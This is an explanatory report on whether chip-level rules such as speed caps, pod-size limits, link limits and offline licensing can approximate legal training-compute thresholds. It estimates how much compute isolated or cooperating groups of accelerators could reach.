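# Approximating a Training-Compute Threshold with Rules Each AI Chip Can Enforce

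## What is a training-compute threshold, and what can one chip know about it?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by a law or draft treaty, above which training an AI model triggers a legal duty or a ban. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Totals for large models have about 25 zeros, so people write them as powers of ten. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a machine performs each second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, their review of enforcement schemes for AI treaties, that a threshold can be set on either the total or the speed. Existing statutes use the total.

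Lawmakers chose compute largely because outsiders may be able to observe it. Large training runs need buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of power, and governments can restrict who buys the chips (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Data and algorithms are much harder to find and count.

The chips here are accelerators, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A common reference point is Nvidia's H100, whose peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real workloads never reach the peak, because the chip waits part of the time for data from memory or from other chips. A workload's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves, and is commonly assumed to be 50% for training.

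AI companies use accelerators for several kinds of work. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs for users.

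### Estimating the total

For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

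For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13), the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. An H100 at half its peak speed performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second, so the run needs 1.2 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 1,400 chips for 100 days.

The formula leaves out some smaller terms. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active parameters. The formula does not fit reinforcement learning well because the model spends much of that stage generating text, so a developer has to count that stage's compute separately.

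### Thresholds in December 2026

The lowest threshold in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This classification brings extra duties for the developer, who can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission publishes as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, keeps the 10^25 figure and lets the Commission amend it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to one. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models,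 block market access*.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes arithmetic on whole numbers, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. It also includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning and other material changes. The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model meets it.

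Other American lawmakers have mostly copied California. New York at first combined a similar compute figure with a floor of $100 million in computing costs, but in March 2026 it dropped the floor and adopted California's language (Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, 2026). Illinois and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives use the same threshold. Congress has passed no such law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, one of which would let a federal body limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include compute.

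The 10^26 figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above that size. A second rule covered clusters, meaning large groups of connected chips, that had both a capacity above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at peak speed) and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order thus treated the connections between chips as part of what makes a cluster fit for training, which no current compute threshold does.

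Treaty proposals set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards, and forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The proposal is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and no government has adopted it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many near-frontier models of 2025 took only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, but argue for the low figure because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Earlier proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

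| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | about 2,300 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | about 23,000 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP per run; 10^20 operations per second plus 100 Gbit/s for clusters | Revoked January 2025 | about 23,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10^24 FLOP | Proposal | about 230 |
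| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | Proposal | 2 or 3 |

The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. Better algorithms make all of these figures outdated. For example, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays statements from Anthropic that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning.

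### What one chip can observe

At half speed, an H100 performs about 4.3 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. That is 1/23,000 of California's threshold, which the chip would need more than 6,000 years to reach alone.

A chip can count its own share of the training compute. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power use. Others record traffic over NVLink, its fast connection to neighbouring chips, and over PCIe, its connection to the host computer. Ansari warns that engineers designed these counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, so a determined owner could probably tamper with them. A regulator would need versions that are harder to tamper with.

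A chip can also identify the chips it is connected to if each holds a secret cryptographic key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a protected area inside a processor can attest to what the processor is running without revealing the user's data. Two chips can prove their identities to each other through the same kind of exchange. This makes it possible to build a chip that communicates at full speed only with chips on a list, which is the idea behind the Fixed Set, a 2024 proposal from the research organisation RAND.

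No chip can measure the total compute used to train a model. An H100's registers don't show whether 10 or 50,000 other chips are working on the same model unless those chips are connected to it, and even then it must rely on their reports of how much computation they have done. A chip also can't measure earlier training. If an engineer loads an existing model for fine-tuning, the chip receives a file of numbers with no record of the compute used to produce them, though California's law counts that compute toward the total. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, would go further and count the compute of both models when a small model is distilled from a larger one (trained on its outputs).

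A chip also can't determine with certainty what its work is for. Training, inference and much scientific simulation are built from the same basic operations, multiplication and addition. The mix of instructions and the patterns of power use and network traffic provide clues, and Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But those classifiers relied partly on data from the whole cluster, and nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work.

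So a threshold on a whole run normally requires someone to add up the work of many chips, using reports from outside any one chip. At present the developer does this. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported figures, and that no regulator has an independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies keep records of chip-hours, but each has only its own, and a customer can spread a run over several providers. For an international agreement, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would have to account for the use of every known AI data centre and also make sure that nobody has hidden ones. The second task is hard today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning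 company; some of the other 4.5 million have no known owner.

### How a training run spreads over many chips

Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and the links between them run at very different speeds. Within a server, or within a rack (the cabinet that holds a stack of servers), distances are short enough for copper wiring to carry large amounts of data cheaply. An H100 in an eight-chip server can send its neighbours up to 450 gigabytes per second, and later Nvidia racks connect 72 chips in the same way at twice that rate. Between racks, data has to cross a network of switches and longer cables. A typical H100 cluster gives each chip a network port of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, one-ninth of the rate inside the server.

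Engineers divide the work with this difference in mind. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different portion of the text. Each chip or group computes its own gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which to adjust the model. The gradients are then averaged and every copy gets the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. For the model with 100 billion parameters, a gradient at two bytes per number is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes less than half a second over one chip's fast links and four seconds over its network port. Real clusters reduce the delay by using many ports at once.

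A model of that size does not fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, so even a single copy has to span several chips. One way to split it is pipeline parallelism, in which each chip holds a few of the model's layers, which process the text one after another. Each chip passes its intermediate results to the next, and the corrections then travel back in the opposite direction. Each handover might send 12,000 numbers per token, or 24 kilobytes, each way. Pipeline traffic grows with every token, whereas a gradient is the same size however much text the copies process before they exchange it. Developers can therefore reduce data-parallel traffic by exchanging gradients less often, at some risk to the quality of the training.

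Engineers also split single layers across chips, which is called tensor parallelism. The chips must then exchange results several times within every layer, so in practice this method is limited to the fast links. Engineers commonly keep each split layer inside one server or rack and send the pipeline and gradient traffic over the slower network.

A 10^26-operation training run on H100s needs about 23,000 chips for 100 days, and those chips can work on one model only if they keep exchanging results. All of this traffic passes through the ports of individual chips, where a chip can measure it and, with suitable hardware, slow or refuse it. Some treaty proposals already include related measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would enforce a threshold either by restricting access to hardware or by regulating how operators configure it. The open question is whether limits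 on each chip and its connections can approximate a limit on total training compute, which a single chip cannot measure.

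## What would the local rules be, and how would a chip enforce them?

A chip can enforce a local rule using only its own measurements and whatever its maker built into it. Two such rules could together approximate a limit on total training compute. A per-chip cap limits one chip's speed, or the number of operations it may perform in a period. A pod limit caps the number of chips that may exchange data at high speed, and it needs a link limit, which caps the data rate between the pod and anything outside it.

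Each rule is weak by itself. If regulators only halved the speed of every H100, a developer could still reach 10^26 operations in 100 days by using 46,000 chips instead of 23,000. If they only limited pod size, each new generation of faster chips would raise the amount a pod can compute. If both rules are in force and links between pods are limited so tightly that pods gain little from cooperating, a training run can use only the compute that one pod performs in the time the developer is willing to wait. These limits work only if the chip's owner cannot secretly alter the hardware and firmware that enforce them.

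### Caps on a single chip

A speed cap is the simplest local rule. The maker builds the chip with fewer arithmetic units, or permanently disables some before sale, so the chip does not need to measure anything to enforce the cap.

A cap on operations per period is more flexible, because the chip can run at full speed until it has used up its allowance. An H100 at half its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a monthly cap of 10^21 would stop it after 23 days. Ansari describes a circuit-level design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each block has a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip stops working properly. An attacker would have to defeat many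 blocks. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.

A monthly cap also needs a clock. If the chip took the date from its host computer, the owner could set the date forward and collect a new allowance. The chip can avoid this by counting its own clock cycles, though an owner might gain a little by overclocking. The chip also has to store its count somewhere that survives a restart, or the owner could get a new allowance by switching it off and on.

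### Limits on memory

A possible third rule limits the memory in each pod. Training a model takes several times more memory than running it, because the chips have to hold the gradient and running averages of past gradients as well as the parameters. The 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, but conventional training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so it could run this model but could not train it without using slower memory elsewhere. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design for data centres, combines a memory limit with a link limit for this reason.

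A chip's fast memory is part of its package, so a pod limit also caps the pod's total. The host computer's memory and storage are harder to control. A chip can use both as overflow space over PCIe but can't reliably measure how much the owner has installed, so somebody would have to inspect the servers.

### Fixed Set

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND made the first proposal for a pod limit, called Fixed Set, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it would operate.

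First, someone assembles a group of chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect only with the others in that pod. The manufacturer would most likely do this before sale.

When the pod starts up, its chips have to recognise one another. Each contains a root of trust, a small protected component that stores a secret key and checks that the chip's firmware is genuine. In a standard check, one chip sends a random number to its neighbour, which signs it with its secret key and returns it. The first chip then checks the signature against its list of members. A chip from outside the pod cannot produce a valid signature, and replaying an old exchange doesn't work because the number is different each time.

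Members then exchange data at full speed but communicate with everything else very slowly. Outside communication can't be blocked completely because the chips need it to load models, receive prompts and return answers. The chips also test for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and shut down if they find one.

One suggested limit on communication outside a pre-authorised pod is less than 1 gigabyte per second. Ansari reports that the 2024 CNAS study discusses this limit, which came from a US government request for comment on its export rules. It is one-fiftieth of the speed of an H100's usual network port and 1/450 of the speed of its NVLink connection. The limit means little until a regulator also specifies the size of the pod and whether the limit applies to each chip or to the whole pod. If it applies to each chip, a pod of 256 chips can send 256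 gigabytes per second, compared with 8 for a pod of eight.

Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators regularly have to replace them. With Fixed Set, a replacement chip is an outsider until someone with the right authority adds it to the other chips' lists. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can make this update process secure. Without a secure process, a pod would shrink each time a chip failed.

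### Limiting the number of linked chips

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser alternative, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect to it. It may communicate with a limited number of other chips, which the owner can choose. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can change the limit. The chips check the limit periodically, and if it has been lowered, they restrict or close connections to comply.

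Limiting how many others each chip may communicate with does not limit the size of a cluster. If the limit were eight, a thousand chips could still train a model together by forming a ring, in which each one exchanges data with only two neighbours. Averaging gradients around a ring is a standard technique in data parallelism. To limit cluster size, the rule has to apply to a closed group whose members all use the same list of permitted chips, so that no chip can belong to two groups and connect them.

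One way to close the group is to have every chip encrypt the data it sends to other chips. Only chips with the right key can use that data, so whoever issues the keys controls how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues trace this idea to the FlexHEG project (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding general-purpose enforcement hardware to AI accelerators. Ansari describes the design as a second processor that sits with the accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that pass in and out. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the hardware erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

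Checking and encrypting all that traffic could slow the accelerator, and Ansari finds no published estimate of the slowdown. With its NVLink ports at full speed, an H100 would have to encrypt 3.6 terabits of data every second. The chip has dedicated encryption circuits for its PCIe connection but not for NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues thought later chips might add NVLink encryption circuits anyway, because customers who want to protect their models from theft need the same feature.

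FlexHEG hardware could also do more than enforce local rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a later three-part report, includes a worked example of counting operations across several accelerators. This is aggregation because each chip has to rely on reports from others, although secure processors rather than a regulator add up the counts.

### Offline Licensing

The RAND paper also proposes Offline Licensing, which limits how much a chip computes. An authority issues a licence for a particular chip as a short, digitally signed file. The chip checks the signature using a public key stored in it by its maker. A valid licence lets the chip perform a set amount of computation, which the chip counts as it works. Ansari reports that once the licence runs out, the chip's performance drops to 1% until the owner supplies a new one. A hundred unlicensed chips could therefore do the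 work of one licensed chip. The scheme is "offline" because the owner can obtain the file elsewhere and copy it across, so the chip needs no live connection to the authority.

Owners must not be able to use the same licence twice. To prevent this, the chip in Petrie's circuit design generates a random number, which the authority includes in the licence it signs. The chip then moves on to a new number, so the old licence no longer works.

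A similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, lets customers pay to activate features already built into their Intel processors. The CNAS study proposes something stricter, a protected module that stops the chip from operating at all unless its firmware is up to date and its licence is valid. It also suggests that chipmakers could start with a firmware update for exported chips and harden the hardware in later generations.

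Whether Offline Licensing counts as a local rule depends on how the authority uses it. If every chip gets an identical licence on the first of each month, the scheme works as a per-chip cap, with the authority's schedule taking the place of a clock on the chip, and nobody has to add up usage across chips. If the authority instead checks what each chip has been doing and adjusts the next licence accordingly, it is aggregating usage, and the rule is no longer local. The same hardware supports both, so a government could introduce licences as a simple cap and later use them for much closer control.

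### Enforcement in the chip or at the pod's edge

A device on the network connection between the pod and the outside world could enforce a link limit instead of the chip. The crudest version is a slow port. A one-gigabit network card, for example, can't send more than 125 megabytes per second, whatever its software settings.

The main advantage of a device at the edge is that it handles all the traffic leaving the pod, so it can limit the total directly. A chip can only limit its own share, and it can't use the shares of idle chips in the pod. An owner could also use the host computer as a bridge to other chips, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. The chip can't reliably tell which bytes the host will pass on, so it would have to slow everything it sends over PCIe. Filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take 80 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second.

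Edge devices also work with chips that already exist. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a simple version in software and tested it on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Their program recorded the traffic between the servers every 15 seconds and raised an alert if the rate or the hourly volume was too high. They estimate that an engineering team could deploy such software in a couple of person-weeks. But they call the program "trivially spoofable" because it ran on the chip owner's machines. An owner could alter the numbers, and short bursts of traffic between readings could also fail to trigger the rate alert.

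Sarbakysh and Moskvin considered a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers, a thousand times lower than the figure in the CNAS study. At that speed, loading 80 gigabytes of model weights would take 22 hours. They suggested allowing occasional bursts, or using a trusted server to inspect each model before sending it into the pod. With a trusted server, an outside party would have to approve every model the owner wanted to run.

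In 2026 the hardware engineering firm Amodo built a prototype that is harder for the owner's software to interfere with. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it limits bandwidth at the level of the compute tray, a shelf in a rack that holds a few accelerators. It uses data processing units (DPUs), separate processors that manage a server's network traffic. Nvidia says that in the racks it announced for 2026, the DPU has dedicated connections to the network cards in each tray. A link limit could therefore in principle use equipment that data centres are already buying.

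Limiting the network cards would not affect NVLink, which connects the trays in Nvidia's large racks. The pod would therefore be the whole rack of 72 chips, and somebody would need to check that no NVLink cables left the rack.

A limiter only has to carry the slow traffic it permits and never needs to examine the contents, whereas a network tap has to keep up with whatever the network carries. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s in which taps record network traffic so that another set of chips can repeat some of the work and compare results. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists manufacturing secure hardware with enough bandwidth as an unsolved problem.

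An owner can evade an edge device by moving the chips to another building or running a second cable around the device. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that whoever checks a pod needs assurance that the monitoring covers every link between servers, and there may be channels that are hard to detect. A limit inside the chip stays with it even if the chip is moved or smuggled.

Link limits have another vulnerability, whether the chips or an edge device enforce them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods. An attacker might then need to break only a handful of chips to join several pods, whereas Offline Licensing would require them to break every chip.

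### How local are the rules?

The rules differ in how much they need from outside once the chips are in use.

| Rule | Set in advance | Needed from outside afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | The chip's top speed | Nothing |
| Cap on operations per period | The allowance | Nothing, if the chip has a clock its owner can't change |
| Fixed Set | The list of members and the link limit | Permission to replace failed chips |
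| Adjustable cap | Each chip's identity and the starting number | Signed messages that change the number |
| Offline Licensing | The authority's public key | A new licence whenever the old one runs out |
| Link limit at the pod's edge | The device and its settings | Inspections for other connections; possibly approval to load models |
| Memory limit | The memory in each chip's package | Inspections of host memory and storage |

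Speed caps and Fixed Set come closest to working without outside help, though even they might involve some paperwork. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal, would require exporters to report regularly on whether chips with such mechanisms still met their certification conditions. But these reports would cover the state of the hardware, and nobody would need to know how much computation each chip had done.

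### How ready is the technology?

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible but has no working prototype) and speculative (a concept without a clear route to implementation). In April 2026 he rated networking limits inside chips speculative and external limits on cluster size near-term. He rated on-chip counting of operations and hardware off-switches "requires R&D". No chip yet has the restriction on outside traffic that Fixed Set needs.

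The prototypes by Amodo and by Sarbakysh and Moskvin are consistent with the near-term rating for external limits, but neither shows whether such a device would survive a determined attack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did little security testing, and their two servers used ordinary Ethernet, with no NVLink. Amodo reports that tougher tests have begun on Lucid Computing's testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team (a group that tries to break the system) controls the test plan and publishes the results.

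Limits inside the chip would take much longer. The CNAS study estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If chipmakers started today, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips without the mechanisms would stay in service during that time, and only edge devices could limit them.

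## How much training compute could one isolated group of chips reach?

With tight enough link limits, the most compute that can go into one model is whatever a single pod can perform:

pod ceiling = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

A pod limit fixes the number of chips, and a speed cap fixes the peak speed. The developer controls utilisation and time.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so a pod of 16 H100s is a useful small case. Their combined peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 15.84 PFLOP/s (one PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the ceiling is

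15.84 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

The 40% figure is lower than the commonly assumed 50% because it comes from real training runs. Lucid Computing cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, one of the best documented figures for a large run.

A common rule for pretraining is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, 5 × 10^22 operations are enough to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Conventional training of such a model takes about 320 gigabytes of memory, a quarter of the 16 chips' total, so time limits the pod well before memory does.

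The same pod would just reach 10^24 operations, where the proposed treaty's ban begins, in 740 days at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. No real run sustains that speed, but an H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so a developer who trains in 8-bit at 50% utilisation performs as many operations in the same time. On that basis, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24. Their draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so switching to 8-bit makes the run faster without reducing its operation count.

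A regulator who wants a guarantee has to assume 8-bit numbers and full speed rather than 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. On those assumptions, 16 H100s could perform at most 2.5 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, five times the estimate above.

### The speed of a 72-chip rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a 72-chip rack. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study, lists its speed as 162 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, one rack would perform 5 × 10^23 operations in 90 days.

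Published figures for this rack range from 162 to 720 PFLOP/s. Nvidia's datasheet gives 360 PFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 720 for 8-bit, and Lucid Computing uses the 720. Halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so lower precision explains only a factor of two in the more than fourfold difference.

Most of the rest comes from sparsity, which means setting many of a model's parameters to zero so that the chip can skip those multiplications. According to a footnote on Nvidia's page for the later GB300 rack, which lists the same 720 and 360 figures, the speeds assume sparsity unless marked otherwise. Ordinary pretraining does not use sparsity, and without it the speeds halve to 360 PFLOP/s in 8-bit and 180 in 16-bit. The cloud company DataCrunch lists 2.5 PFLOP/s per chip for the rack in 16-bit, which also comes to 180 across 72 chips.

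The last 10% comes from a difference between two versions of the chip. The hardware seller Exxact reproduces Nvidia's table for an eight-chip server, which works out to 2.25 PFLOP/s per chip without sparsity. Multiplying that by 72 gives Rahman's 162 PFLOP/s. The rack's chips are slightly faster, so its 90-day ceiling is closer to 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Lucid Computing's estimates depend on the choice of figure. Lucid assumes that a rack trains at 2.88 × 10^17 operations per second, which is 40% of 720 PFLOP/s. Without sparsity, the rate would be half that, and Lucid's 10^27-operation reference run would need about 880 racks for three months, rather than the 440 it calculates. Its estimated slowdown factors would also halve, because they are proportional to the speed of an unrestricted rack.

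The next table compares the 16-H100 case with pods that companies already sell, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. The speeds come from Rahman, except for the Vera Rubin rack, where they come from Nvidia.

| Pod | Peak speed (PFLOP/s) | Ceiling in 90 days (FLOP) | Ceiling in 740 days (FLOP) | Pods needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 15.84 | 4.9 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^23 | about 2,000 |
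| Nvidia GB200 rack, 72 chips | 162 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^24 | about 200 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix, 384 chips | 230 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^24 | about 140 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack, 72 chips | 288 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 7.4 × 10^24 | about 110 |
| Google TPU v5p pod, 8,960 chips | 4,113 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8 |

A single Google pod could exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days and California's 10^26 in two years. A rule that accepted such a pod as one closed group would therefore have no effect on a run just above either threshold.

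Finishing a 10^26-operation training run in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. If those chips were in truly isolated pods of 16, nobody could use them all to train one model.

### What happens when pods cooperate

Pods still need some connection to the outside, so they can exchange a little data and cooperate slowly. The total then becomes

total training compute = number of cooperating pods × pod ceiling ÷ slowdown factor

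The slowdown factor is the number of chip-hours a run needs under the limits, divided by the number it would need without them. A factor of 1 means the limits add no chip-hours.

In Rahman's simulations, one pod of 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation reaches about 8 × 10^23 operations in 740 days, slightly less than the proposed treaty allows. Two such pods joined by a household-speed internet connection of 100 megabits per second have a slowdown factor of about 1.26, so together they reach 1.3 × 10^24 operations in the same time, more than the treaty allows.

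No local rule limits the number of cooperating pods. A chip can check that every neighbour is on its list and that its outside traffic stays below the link limit, but both checks succeed whether the pod is working alone or with 5,000 others. Ansari calls splitting a run into permitted pieces "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting up cash deposits to avoid reports to the authorities.

The rules therefore increase the hardware a training run needs but don't cap its total compute. With a slowdown factor of 10, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes 320,000 H100s. With a factor of 100, it takes 3.2 million, which is about a sixth of the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Pod size affects these figures only through the slowdown factor, which is larger for smaller pods because they send more of their traffic over slow links.

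The more chips a developer can get, the larger the slowdown factor must be. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips. If all were H100s, they could perform 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Keeping such a fleet below California's threshold would require a slowdown factor of at least 6, compared with 60 for the EU's threshold and 600 for the treaty's ban. A regulator who sets link limits for today's largest fleet would have to revise them as fleets grow.

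The limits would cap the total only if each added pod increased the slowdown factor enough to cancel its own contribution, and existing estimates suggest that it wouldn't. For one low-communication training method, Epoch AI estimates a penalty of 1.5 for 8 pods and, by simple extrapolation, 6 for 10,000, not counting any time lost waiting for slow links. At that penalty, 10,000 pods would do the work of about 1,700 unrestricted ones.

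Any limit on the number of pods has to come from outside the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if developers learn to train dangerous models across permitted clusters, governments could ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or have intelligence agencies search for the operations. Rahman favours a registry that tracks who owns each chip. Splitting a run wastes computation, so a split run needs more chips than an ordinary one, and a developer would find it harder to obtain them all without leaving a record. A registry requires much less information than adding up FLOP, since officials would count chips, not the computation each had done. But it is still outside accounting, and it can't show whether two registered pods are training the same model.

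Scher and colleagues try to address cooperation between pods in their legal definition of a cluster. It covers chips in the same place, chips with combined links above 25 gigabits per second, and any chips "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition would cover 5,000 slow pods training one model, but only an inspector could enforce it. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, argues that governing AI compute as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

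### How long can a run last?

Every ceiling above also grows with the length of the training run. Economic considerations limit that length, but a chip can't, because a developer can save a half-trained model to a file, load it months later and continue.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who has a fixed budget and wants the most computation by a deadline. Waiting allows the developer to buy better chips, but leaves less time to use them. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, waiting a little longer raises the chips' speed by a fraction g per year of delay. It also shortens a run of length L by a fraction 1/L. The two effects balance when

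L = 1/g

If hardware improves at an estimated 0.28 per year, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years, because a run that started later on better chips would overtake a longer one. Including progress in algorithms reduces the best length to 1.2 years, because a developer usually fixes the training method at the start, so waiting also gives it better algorithms.

Epoch AI has since updated the estimate, finding that the compute needed for the same result falls to a third each year, while the computation chips deliver per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. In continuous terms these rates are 1.10 and 0.30, so L is 1/(1.10 + 0.30) of a year, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Actual training times have been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year and would reach that limit around May 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes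 that runs have rarely exceeded six months. Over 8.6 months, a pod of 16 H100s could reach 1.4 × 10^23 operations, and a GB200 rack 1.5 × 10^24.

This bound depends on how fast the field is moving. A treaty that slowed AI progress would make long runs more attractive, because a developer would lose less by committing to old chips and methods. Using the formula that includes rising budgets, Rahman calculates a limit of about 4.5 months at today's growth rates. Under the treaty, he assumes annual growth of 6% in hardware efficiency, 50% in software efficiency and 3% in spending, which raises the limit to 740 days (about 24 months). The same pod could then put more than five times as much compute into one model.

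Secrecy, however, favors shorter runs. Rahman points out that whistleblowers and inspectors have more chances to discover a longer run, although a shorter one needs more chips and sites. He also finds that six-month runs still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins.

Even without a treaty, the argument implies only that a long run is a poor way to compete for the best model. A developer who merely wants a model above the threshold might accept the delay, especially if the limits rule out a faster run. A 90-day run would take 15 months on the same chips if the limits slowed it by a factor of 5, and about 25 years if they slowed it by a factor of 100. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider longer runs a minor problem because they expect reasonable link limits to slow training by roughly 100 times.

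Developers can also add chips partway through a run, which is why Epoch AI leaves rising budgets out of its updated estimate. Even under Fixed Set, a new pod could join the run at any time.

### What a cap on cumulative operations adds

A cap on the operations each chip may perform in a period replaces speed, utilisation and precision with one fixed number:

pod ceiling = number of chips × allowance per period × number of periods

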